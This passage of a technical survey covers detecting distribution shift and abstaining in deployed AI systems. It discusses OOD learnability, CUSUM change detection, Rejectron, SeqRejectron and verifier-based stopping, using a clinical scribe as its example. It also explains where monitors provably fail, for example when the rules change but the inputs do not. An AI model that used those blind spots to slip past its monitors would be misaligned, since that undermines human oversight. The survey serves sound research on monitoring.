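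- **Data that fill a known region.** Learning is possible if the familiar and unfamiliar data together cover a known region, without thinning out or piling up too much anywhere, and some classifier in a class of limited flexibility makes no errors.

The first condition holds for all text up to a fixed length, but this helps little. A learner could accept only the inputs it had already seen, which would eventually work for any finite set, but it would need a sample comparable in size to the number of possible transcripts. Until then, it would flag nearly every new patient. The third condition is more useful because it lets the learner infer that unfamiliar data must be wherever familiar data are absent. It also excludes the playback fault, which puts all the data on a single point.

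### Garov and Chaudhuri's reply

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic, since detectors often work reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues require what Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability, where a fixed number of examples is enough for every pair of distributions considered. Garov and Chaudhuri also study non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm determines when to stop taking examples. It must eventually stop and return a good detector, but the number of examples may depend on the familiar distribution. They also drop the limits on which classifiers the algorithm may choose.

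One simple positive result assumes that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The algorithm accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because none can be within τ of a training example. Its false-alarm rate falls as the training examples fill in the familiar region. If the familiar region could be arbitrarily large, no number of examples chosen in advance is always enough, but the algorithm can keep collecting examples until it has covered most of the familiar distribution.

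Garov and Chaudhuri obtain the following results for inputs described by two or more numbers:

| Assumption | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with a fixed number? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
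| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex (has no holes or dents) | No | No |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result. Suppose the familiar data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any finite number of examples leaves small gaps between them. The same examples could also have come from a familiar distribution that excludes one of these gaps, with all the unfamiliar inputs at a single point inside it. If the algorithm accepts inputs in that gap, it may miss every unfamiliar input, and if it flags inputs in all such gaps, it flags most familiar inputs.

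Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for any algorithm, some such case gives an expected error rate of at least π(1 − π). If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar (π = 0.1), this is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error rate of never flagging anything. The same construction disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that their compatibility condition is enough for any class learnable in the ordinary supervised sense.

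The positive results provide guarantees against misses, which the conformal tests could not, but they depend on an assumption that a developer cannot verify using familiar data. The developer has to know τ in advance. A transcript in which "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain" may be very close to a familiar one, and a detector that accepts everything nearby would miss it.

The number of examples needed can also be enormous. In two dimensions, for a familiar region of diameter at most 10τ, the proof's method needs about 155,000 examples to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. The method divides the space into up to 800 small squares and requires at least one example in every square that matters. With 384 dimensions, as in the text embeddings that Zhou and colleagues used, the bound on the number of cells is about 10⁹⁹⁶. Real text probably occupies a tiny part of this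 space, so fewer examples might be enough, but the proof doesn't show how many.

Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results do not fully explain why detectors work on so many benchmarks. They suggest studying average cases instead of worst ones, or giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. Rejectron, covered in the next section, uses such a batch. Its guarantee holds under arbitrary covariate shift, but covers errors on the inputs it answers, not failures to detect unfamiliar inputs.

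### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Concept shift poses a different problem. The scribe could hear the same distribution of conversations in two different worlds. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, insurers start requiring every note before a spine operation to state how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has tried, so many of the scribe's usual notes become inadequate.

Suppose a monitor sees the conversations, the scribe's drafts and its internal activations, but no labels (no final notes, corrections or complaints). The drafts and activations depend only on the conversations and perhaps on random numbers, so everything the monitor sees has the same distribution in both worlds. Its alarm time τ is determined by what it sees. Therefore

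P(τ ≤ t in the changed world) = P(τ ≤ t in the unchanged world) for every t.

The probability of detecting the new rule by any deadline equals the probability of a false alarm by that deadline. If the monitor has an average run length of 20,000 notes and the hospital writes 100 a day, the expected time to an alarm is 200 working days whether or not the rule has changed. A more powerful monitor can't improve on this, and neither can using the scribe's stated confidence, which depends on the same conversations.

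If the conversations also change slightly, the probability of an alarm by time t can exceed the false-alarm probability by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new streams of conversations up to that time.

Some monitors that seem to need no labels still get information about the right answers. Zhou and colleagues' detector used clinicians' edits, so it could in principle detect a new documentation rule once clinicians began to edit for it. Bad notes can also change the inputs, but only after the harm has happened. For example, patients whose insurers refused to pay may come back and talk about it, which changes the distribution of conversations.

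The impossibility result no longer applies if even a small random sample of notes is labeled. If a specialist who knows the new rule reviews one note in 20, chosen at random, the first review after the change comes on average at the twentieth note. Detection still takes time, but it no longer depends on a chance false alarm.

### Lorden's bound on delay

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) studied how soon a monitor can raise an alarm after a change that does affect its data, a problem that arises in quality control. His measure of delay averages over the observations after the change but takes the worst case over the time of the change and the data seen before it.

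For independent observations with known distributions P before the change and Q after it, every monitor with an average run length of at least γ satisfies

worst-case delay ≥ (log γ / D(Q‖P)) × (1 + o(1)),

where log is the natural logarithm and o(1) is a correction that vanishes as γ grows. The numerator is the amount of evidence the monitor needs before it can raise an alarm without breaking its promise about false alarms. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old,

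D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(q(X)/p(X))],

where q and p are the two densities (or probabilities). It measures how much evidence each new observation supplies on average.

The formula can be derived with a rough argument. If nothing has changed, a run of m observations that looks typical of Q appears by chance with probability about e^(−mD). A monitor that raises an alarm at every such run therefore gives a false alarm about once every e^(mD) observations. To keep the average number of observations between false alarms above γ, m has to be at least log γ / D.

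In the clinic where the share of children rises from 10% to 40%, a child's visit supplies log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 units of evidence for the change, and an adult's supplies log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41. After the change, the average is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.31. With an average run length of 20,000, the monitor needs log 20,000 = 9.9 units, so the bound is about 32 patients. Smaller changes take much longer:

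| Divergence D(Q‖P) | γ = 1,000 | γ = 20,000 | γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 99 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 691 | 990 | 1,382 |

If a score is normally distributed and only its mean changes, a divergence of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of 0.45 standard deviations, and 0.01 to a shift of 0.14. Making false alarms fifty times rarer, from one in 20,000 to one in a million, adds only 40% to the delay, but halving the shift quadruples it. At an average run length of 20,000, WATCH's delays of 102 to 156 observations would be close to the best possible only if the divergence of the monitored data were between about 0.06 and 0.10.

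### CUSUM

The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, attains the bound as γ grows. It keeps a running total of the evidence and never lets it fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(q(Xₜ)/p(Xₜ))),

and it raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. In the clinic, a child adds 1.39 to the total and an adult subtracts 0.41. Before the change the total loses 0.23 per patient on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the change it gains 0.31 per patient. Resetting at zero keeps a long quiet period from building up a debt that new evidence would have to pay off, which was the problem with the plain test martingale.

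CUSUM is closely related to the betting methods. If a new bettor joins at every observation and each observation multiplies every bettor's wealth by q(Xₜ)/p(Xₜ), then at an alarm Sₜ is the logarithm of the largest bettor's wealth. The bets are fair while nothing has changed, so the largest bettor's wealth is an e-detector, and a threshold of h = log γ gives an average run length of at least γ.

Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms. In 1986 Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at every false-alarm level, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. If CUSUM's threshold gives it an average run length of exactly γ, no other rule with an average run length of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay.

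The choice of delay measure matters little here. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* used the average delay given that no alarm came before the change, and the lower bound for that measure is the same ratio, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022).

However, developers rarely know P and Q. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) assumes only that each belongs to a known set of distributions, so the developer still has to state which changes are possible. Under certain conditions, the best rule for the worst case is a CUSUM designed for one particular pair of distributions from these sets. If the true pair is different, this CUSUM takes longer to detect the change than one designed for the true pair, by a factor that the paper bounds.

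Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, instead fixes the detection delay and minimises false alarms, which suits a system with a safety deadline. By Lorden's formula, if the divergence is 0.5 and the alarm has to come within 10 observations on average, the average run length before a false alarm can be only about e⁵, or 150 observations.

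According to *Sequential change-point detection*, CUSUM's delay formula still holds for dependent observations if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant, which then replaces the divergence. But the monitor needs the likelihood of each observation given the earlier ones, which is hard to obtain for clinical conversations or agent runs.

### The bound applied to hallucinations

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied this theory to language models that begin to make things up partway through an answer. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated passages; 943 of the answers contained at least one such passage. The detectors used 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5, so with one false alarm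 per 100 tokens the bound on detection delay is log 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations they caught, and no detector caught even a third. Including the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. The hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a correct alarm often came near or after the end of the passage. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so the false-alarm limit allowed roughly one false alarm per answer.

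Itkin also proves that a CUSUM built on any score other than the log-likelihood ratio (up to rescaling) accumulates evidence at a rate below the divergence. The learned score's rate was only 1/4.5 of the estimated divergence, which accounts for much of the gap. But the divergence estimate of 3.5 assumes that the 33 measurements are independent and normally distributed, and a CUSUM based on the same assumption took 41 tokens, so the true bound could be quite different from 1.3. Lorden's formula is also least reliable when the average run length is as short as 100.

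### Harm before the alarm

A change-point alarm limits how much harm accumulates. Suppose a change makes 20% of the scribe's notes seriously wrong, and the monitor has an average run length of 20,000 notes between false alarms. Even the best monitor then has a worst-case average of about 20 bad notes before the alarm if the divergence is 0.1, and about 200 if it is 0.01. Without a monitor, the errors could continue for months. If clinicians can find and correct the bad notes afterwards, the delay before the alarm may be acceptable.

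The alarm cannot reliably prevent harm from the first action after a change. In the clinic example, no observation is more than four times as likely after the change as before it. If the monitor's chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20,000 at each consultation, its chance of raising an alarm at the first consultation after the change is at most 4 in 20,000, however it combines the new observation with the old ones.

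If a change is so large that the first new input would have been almost impossible before, a test on that input could block the action, provided the test runs before the system acts and its score picks up the difference. After a subtler change, the first action goes ahead. This matters little when the system writes a draft that a clinician will read, but a great deal when it can delete a database or send a payment. For actions like these, the developer needs a safeguard that does not depend on detecting a change, such as requiring a person's approval every time.

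## Learning when to abstain: Rejectron and SeqRejectron

A hospital may not care whether its scribe recognises an unfamiliar consultation, as long as the notes it writes without deferring are right. No useful detector catches every shift, but there are proofs of correctness on the inputs a system accepts, and these hold for any new input distribution, provided the right answers have not changed. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for such proofs, called PQ learning, and an algorithm that achieves it, called Rejectron.

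### PQ learning

The name comes from the two distributions involved: P, which produced the training data, and Q, which produces the inputs after deployment. The learning algorithm receives n examples from P with their right answers and n examples from Q without answers. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that h may answer, and the system defers on everything else. If f(x) is the right answer for input x, then with probability at least 1 − δ the output must satisfy

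Pr[x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from Q,

Pr[x is not in S] ≤ ε, for x drawn from P.

The upper line limits errors after deployment, and the lower line rules out a system that always defers.

The guarantee limits deferrals on the old data instead of the new because no algorithm can keep the deferral rate on new data low for every Q. If P and Q have nothing in common, deferring on every new input may be the only safe choice. By the total-variation bound from the previous section, the system defers on at most a share ε + TV(P, Q) of the new inputs.

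The error bound limits wrong answers as a share of all deployment inputs, including those the system rejects. If a system answers only 2% of its spine surgery questions and gets half of those wrong, its PQ error rate is just 1%, but its answers are too unreliable to trust. A developer who cites a PQ guarantee should also report what share of deployment inputs the system answers.

### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

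Rejectron works with a fixed class of possible classifiers, which must contain the true rule f. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled training data.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the rival that disagrees with h on the most new examples that Rejectron still accepts.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new examples, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

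The theory covers yes/no answers, so it would apply to a single decision by the scribe, such as whether to add a warning that a drug dose is high. Suppose the right rule is to warn above a certain dose, which the scribe must infer from its training data. In that data, no dose up to 40 mg had a warning and every dose from 60 mg up had one, and the scribe sets its threshold at 50 mg. Of 1,000 doses from the new department, 80 are between 40 and 50 mg and 150 are between 50 and 60 mg. The value of ε is 5%.

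A rival with a threshold just below 60 mg also fits the training data, and it disagrees with the scribe on the 150 doses between 50 and 60 mg. That is 15% of the new doses, so Rejectron rejects this range. A rival with a threshold of 40 mg disagrees on another 8%, and Rejectron rejects that range too. No rival disagrees on any of the remaining doses, so the algorithm stops.

Few errors remain when Rejectron stops, because the true rule f fits the training data and is therefore one of the possible rivals. The algorithm doesn't need to identify which one. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new examples that Rejectron still accepts, f would disagree with h on every one of those errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

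Rejectron rejects few familiar inputs. It rejects none of the training examples, because h and all its rivals agree on them. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Unless the training set is small, a rejection rule built from so few classifiers is too simple to accept every training example and still reject many other inputs from the same distribution.

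Rejectron defers on inputs whose answer the training data leave in doubt, whether or not the inputs are novel, and only if they are common enough in the new data to matter. A dose of 300 mg may be unlike anything in the training data, but Rejectron answers because every threshold that fits those data calls for a warning. It can defer on a dose of 50 mg, which is well within the familiar range, because some thresholds that fit the data call for a warning and others don't. If only 3% of the new doses had been in the doubtful range, Rejectron would have answered for all of them and risked being wrong on 3% of the new doses.

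Rejectron rejects inputs only when a single rival classifier disagrees on many of them at once, which it can check only with unlabelled data. A simpler rule would reject every input on which any two fitting classifiers disagree. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this rule can reject everything even when P and Q are the same, because for any given new input, a large class usually contains two fitting classifiers that disagree.

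The same feature protects against a fault or an attacker that makes the scribe repeat one mistake. In the earlier playback-fault example, one consultation makes up nearly all of the new data. If the scribe gets that consultation wrong, the true rule disagrees with the scribe on nearly all of the new data, so Rejectron has to reject the consultation.

### Data requirements and an experiment

The number of examples depends on the flexibility of the class, which theorists measure by its VC dimension d. For linear classifiers on k features, d is k + 1. With n examples from each distribution, Rejectron's error rate is at most 2ε* and its rejection rate on familiar inputs at most ε*, where

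ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For a linear classifier on nine features (d = 10) and δ = 5%, getting ε* down to 5% takes about 440,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. The error rate is then at most 10%. These are worst-case figures, and a real system may do much better, but some of this need for data is unavoidable. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error shrinks roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can get the combined rate of errors and rejections below about √(d/n), so halving that rate takes four times as many labelled examples.

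Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment on handwritten letters, with a classifier trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half of the images in one test set were capitals, and half of those in another were near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had got wrong, each with one pixel slightly altered. They used the simplest version of their method, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from new ones and rejects any image that looks clearly new. At a suitable threshold, it rejected few familiar letters and left few errors on either test set.

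For comparison, they tested SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain using only the training data. Its error rate was 0.8% on the test set with capitals but 77% on the one with repeated mistakes. No method that ignores the new data can defend against this attack, because the attacker needs only one confident mistake to repeat. However, the experiment gives little evidence about harder problems, because the two kinds of new image were easy to tell apart from the old ones and the simplified method skips the search for rivals on which the proof depends.

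### What the proof assumes

Rejectron needs unlabelled data from deployment before it can select which inputs to reject. A hospital could record a few weeks of consultations in spine surgery and run Rejectron on them before using the scribe there. The guarantee then covers consultations from the same distribution as those recordings, so the hospital needs new recordings if the patients change again. Alternatively, the hospital could run Rejectron on each day's consultations as a batch, to select which consultations in that batch to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this case, and it holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the inputs.

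PQ learning also requires the right answer for each input to stay the same, so it handles any covariate shift but not concept shift. If the new department wants warnings above 30 mg, the scribe will be wrong about doses of 35 mg, and Rejectron will accept them because every rival that fits the old data is wrong about them too.

The class of classifiers must contain the true rule, or at least a good approximation. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to a share η of both the old and the new inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate are both below √(η/8). If η is 2%, this limit is 5%. A developer can estimate how well the class fits the old data but has no labels to check its fit on the new data.

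They also warn against using PQ learning as a substitute for representative data. Commercial software for classifying gender from photographs has been much less accurate for people with dark skin. A system that rejected most of their photographs would make fewer errors but would still treat them worse. Similarly, a scribe that defers on most children's consultations might meet its error bound, but the hospital would do better to collect more children's records.

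### A price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade's paper replaces the two separate limits with a single cost. Each wrong answer costs 1 and each abstention costs a fixed amount α. For each new input, their algorithm chooses a probability of abstaining so as to minimise the worst-case average cost over all classifiers that fit the training data. The true rule is one of these, so the real cost cannot exceed the worst case. The expected cost per input is at most

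α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With α = 0.1, a total variation distance of 0.3, d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. Since the penalty for abstaining is never negative, the error rate is at most 6% on average. With the same number of examples and δ = 5%, Rejectron's theorem only guarantees an error rate of at most 57%.

The improvement is possible because the algorithm no longer has to keep rejections on old data below a separate limit. A single loss is less informative, because a bound of 0.03 would allow the system to abstain on 30% of inputs even if nothing has changed. The bound also applies only to the average over possible samples, so the loss at a particular hospital could be higher.

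### Accepting or rejecting a whole department

A hospital might prefer a single decision about whether the scribe can work in spine surgery at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that either reject the entire set of new data or accept it and return a classifier. The algorithm must accept if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, and whenever it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution must be at most ε. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

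One method compares the averages of the input features, and of products of a few features at a time, between the old and new data. If any average differs too much, the method rejects the new data. For suitable classes of rules, matching averages are enough to prove that a classifier trained on the old data also works on the new data.

This test can reject a department over a trivial difference. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives versions that accept when the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is at most on the order of the permitted error. The paper also gives the first reasonably fast PQ learners for several standard classes, such as linear classifiers with normally distributed training data.

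### Computing the answer in reasonable time

Rejectron has to find the best-fitting classifier for artificial data sets with conflicting labels, which is computationally hard even for simple classes of classifiers. Developers can substitute an ordinary training procedure, but if that procedure misses a rival classifier, the algorithm may stop too early and the proof no longer applies.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in PQ learning. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that PQ learning is equivalent to learning from data in which only one of the two labels can be wrong. They also showed that a fast PQ learner for rules of the form "A and B and not C" would yield a fast learner for DNFs, which are rules such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Theorists have sought a fast DNF learner for decades.

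Deciding about a whole department at once is no easier in general. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, without assumptions about the training distribution, any efficient solution to that problem gives an efficient solution to PQ learning. An algorithm that rejects a set of new data has told it apart from the old data, and a developer can combine many such decisions to work out which individual inputs to reject. The paper also showed that, for linear classifiers, letting the learner ask for the right answers to inputs of its choice before it sees the new data avoids the difficulty.

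Another way is to assume that the training data have a convenient distribution. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) first train a classifier on the old data. Their algorithm then looks for a simple polynomial of the features whose average, counting only inputs with a given predicted label, is much larger in the new data than in the old. It rejects the inputs on which this polynomial is very large and repeats the search. Each round rejects a share of the new data at least R times the share of the old data it rejects, so all the rounds together reject at most about 1/R of the old data.

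For DNFs of size s on k features, this reduces the running time from about k^√s to about k^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors. The result holds when the features behave like independent fair coin flips, which hospital records do not. The error bound is also sensitive to mistakes by the best rule. If the system may reject 5% of familiar inputs and the best rule is wrong on 0.5% of the training data, the bound on the error rate for new data is at least 20%.

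### From single answers to whole runs

An agent makes a sequence of decisions, and each action affects what it sees next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this setting with SeqRejectron, an algorithm for agents that learn by imitating an expert.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to request insurers' approval for scans and operations. For primary care, the hospital has logged every screen an experienced staff member saw and every action they took. For spine surgery, it has recorded only the same person's screens, not their actions. Goel and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where a company may have full control data from its own cars but only dashcam videos from another city.

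A policy π chooses an action in each state, and the expert follows an unknown policy π*. The training environment M and the test environment N may respond to actions in completely different ways. The learner receives m trajectories of states and actions from M, and n trajectories of states only from N. It returns a selective policy, which consists of a policy π and a rule that sets a stopping time τ. The rule may use everything seen so far but must decide before the next action. A run has at most H steps, and each step has a cost.

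The selective policy must satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness:** in M, the probability that the agent stops early is at most ε.
- **Soundness:** in N, the agent's expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's expected cost, under the same stopping rule, by at most ε.

Soundness compares the agent with the expert, so if the staff member regularly leaves out a required document, the omission does not count against an agent that does the same. Stopping can also do harm, for instance by leaving a request half finished. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over at τ and the comparison covers the whole run. A bound on this version shows that, on average, the agent does not leave the expert in a much worse situation.

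### Validators

SeqRejectron starts with all the policies in a fixed class Π that match the expert on every recorded action in M. It picks any one of them, π₀, to run the agent, and a small set of others as validators. At each step, every validator chooses an action for the current state, and the agent stops as soon as any validator's action differs from π₀'s.

We assume for now that policies are deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in the same state. As long as π₀ chooses the same actions as the expert, both produce the same distribution of states, and the agent has no excess cost. Excess cost can arise only in runs where π₀ departs from the expert before any validator disagrees with π₀. If this happens in at most a fraction ρ of runs, the excess cost is at most ρC_max, where C_max is the largest possible cost of a run.

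Nobody knows what the expert would do in N, so the validators have to give early enough warning whichever fitting policy is the expert's. Using every fitting policy as a validator would achieve this, but then the agent might stop in nearly every run, even in M. The main result is that about 1/ρ validators are enough, however many policies there are and however long the runs are.

The proof treats the choice as a game in which a challenger picks a fitting policy and the other player picks K validators. On each recorded run from N, the challenger scores a point if its policy disagrees with π₀ strictly earlier than every validator does.

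If the validator player knows the probabilities with which the challenger picks each policy, it can draw its K validators independently with the same probabilities. The challenger's policy and the validators are then K + 1 draws from one distribution, so by symmetry each is equally likely to be the earliest to disagree. At most one can be strictly earliest, so the challenger scores with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The conformal p-value's guarantee follows from the same exchangeability argument.

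The validator player does not actually know the challenger's probabilities. But by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the player can do just as well committing first in a game like this. So a single way of drawing K validators at random keeps the challenger's chance to at most 1/(K + 1) for every fitting policy, including the expert's. With K = 20, this bound is 4.8%.

That 4.8% is an average over possible validator sets, so a particular set could be worse. SeqRejectron therefore draws several sets and uses all their validators. Only one set needs to be good, because extra validators can make the agent stop earlier but never later.

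### How many demonstrations it takes

A simpler approach would run Rejectron separately at each step. If each step may go wrong with probability γ, a run of H steps may go wrong with probability up to Hγ, so γ has to be about ε/H. The number of examples grows as 1/γ², which gives

m and n of order H² log|Π| / ε²

when C_max is 1, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. For a run of 50 steps, the factor H² is 2,500. SeqRejectron checks whole runs and needs only

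m and n of order log|Π| / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The length of the run can still matter indirectly. If longer runs can cost more, C_max grows, and if the agent uses a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with H. Neither happens when one network handles every step and the main cost is a single possible failure, such as submitting a wrong request.

The theorem also gives constants. Let η be the share of recorded runs on which the validators may be too late, and let

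Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × log|Π| + log(5/δ),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stops early in M with probability at most 2Z/m, and its excess cost in N is at most

C_max × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

leaving out a small term for computational error.

For a class of one million policies, with δ = 5% and η = 5%, SeqRejectron uses up to 7 × 40 = 280 validators, and Z is about 3,890. The hospital needs about 155,000 logged runs to keep early stops in primary care at or below 5%, and about 517,000 screen recordings to keep the excess cost in spine surgery at or below 10% of C_max. These numbers are the same whether runs have 50 steps or 5,000, but few hospitals have that many recordings.

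The theorem bounds how often the agent stops in N only by the total variation distance between the expert's state trajectories in the two environments, plus some smaller terms. In a very different environment, the agent may therefore stop at the start of every run.

### Stochastic policies and imperfect experts

Language models usually choose their outputs at random. Two such policies may have slightly different probabilities at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance between each validator's action probabilities p and those of π₀, q:

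d² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a)), summed over actions a.

The agent stops when any validator's total exceeds a threshold θ. If π₀ chooses each of two actions with probability 50% and a validator chooses them with probabilities 60% and 40%, each step adds about 0.005 to that validator's total. A threshold of 0.1 then stops the agent at the 20th step. If the two policies never choose the same action, a single step adds 1.

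This case needs more data. Goel and colleagues prove that any algorithm that takes its policy from Π needs at least on the order of log|Π|/ε³ labelled examples in the worst case, even if a run has only one step and the learner knows both state distributions exactly. Their own algorithm may need many more:

| Case | Labelled runs grow as | Increase for a tenfold smaller ε |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policies | 1/ε² | 100 times |
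| Stochastic policies, lower bound for any algorithm | 1/ε³ | 1,000 times |
| Stochastic policies, upper bound for SeqRejectron | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times |

The true value lies somewhere between the last two rows, but exactly where is unknown. If the expert takes over after a stop and the expert's random choices have little effect on the outcome, SeqRejectron's bound improves to 1/ε³.

The results so far require the expert's policy to be in Π. If it isn't, let Δ be the probability that the best policy in Π departs from the expert at least once in a run, in whichever environment this is more likely. A modified algorithm for deterministic policies then has early stops and excess cost of order √Δ, however much data it gets. Δ can grow with the length of the run, so run length matters again. For example, if the best policy departs from the expert at 0.1% of steps, independently, it does so in about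 5% of 50-step runs, and √Δ is about 22%. The same analysis applies when different people made the recordings in the two environments, as long as some policy in Π is close to both of theirs.

### Distance from language-model agents

The only experiment with SeqRejectron used LunarLander, a simple video game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The training environment had no wind, and the test environment had wind and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the learner got 30 labelled runs and 30 unlabelled ones. With a suitable threshold, the agent almost never handed over to the expert in the training environment but often did in the windy one. This kept its penalties well below those of an agent that never handed over. Adding validators made it hand over more often, but the effect soon levelled off.

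The experiment supports the general idea of stopping when policies that fit the data disagree, but it does not test the theorem. Goel and colleagues replaced the game with a heuristic that picks three validators, because they know of no efficient exact method for stochastic policies. At their preferred threshold, θ = 2, the theorem bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's and the expert's runs by 3(θ + η), which is more than 6. That distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound provides no guarantee.

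For a language-model agent, the size of the policy class is a much bigger problem. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(128 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 89 billion. With the same δ and η as before, the theorem would require about 10¹⁵ logged runs. Even if the developer froze the model and trained only 10,000 parameters, the theorem would require more than a billion runs. Counting parameters probably overstates how much data a model needs, but nobody has proved a useful bound for this case.

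Actions are also harder to compare when they are text. Two validators may write the same email in different words, or reach the same file with different commands. An exact comparison would stop the agent almost immediately, so the developer would need a reliable way to decide when two actions are equivalent, which the theorem assumes is available. Running 280 validators at every step would also take a lot of compute if each were a separate language model.

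The recordings from the deployment environment have to show a trusted expert doing the agent's job, and for a new product there may be no such expert. If there is one, the transcript of a text-based task usually includes the expert's earlier commands as part of the state, so the developer could train the agent on those actions instead. SeqRejectron is most useful when observations are plentiful but actions are hidden, which is more typical of driving than of software work.

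A developer could still train a few policies on the same demonstrations and stop the agent when the policies disagree about something important. Without the theorem, the developer would need evidence that this rule works from test runs in the new environment, with experts checking what the agent did before it stopped.

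## Stopping an agent partway through a task: E-valuator

SeqRejectron needs recordings of an expert at work in the new environment, which few developers are likely to have. But they may have a verifier, a model that scores an agent's progress after each step, usually as a probability that the run will succeed. A verifier can be a general language model that reads the run so far, or a process-reward model, which developers train to judge single steps. Stopping the agent when its score drops below a threshold picked by eye puts no limit on how many good runs are stopped. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) converts the scores of any verifier into a stopping rule with a provable limit on these false alarms.

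### Why single steps cannot be the calibration examples

Conformal tests require examples that were equally likely to come in any order, but each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones. If the agent that requests insurers' approval opens the wrong patient's record at step 3, the verifier may give every later step a low score, a pattern that a random shuffle would rarely produce. Late steps also come only from long runs, which are often the ones going wrong.

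Even a valid guarantee for each step gives only a weak guarantee for the whole run. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently, a successful run of 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the steps aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how they are related.

Confidence estimates have the same problem. An estimate is calibrated if predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an example of an agent with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Stating 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the run. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step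 needs heads and the second needs tails, it never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

and the confidence at each step contains no information about ρ.

Lin and colleagues also measured this effect on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which agents had up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the true probability of getting through 20 steps without an error was 62%. For 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The product was too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

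Sadhuka and colleagues avoid these problems by treating each whole run as one example. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent draws from one distribution.

### From verifier scores to a density ratio

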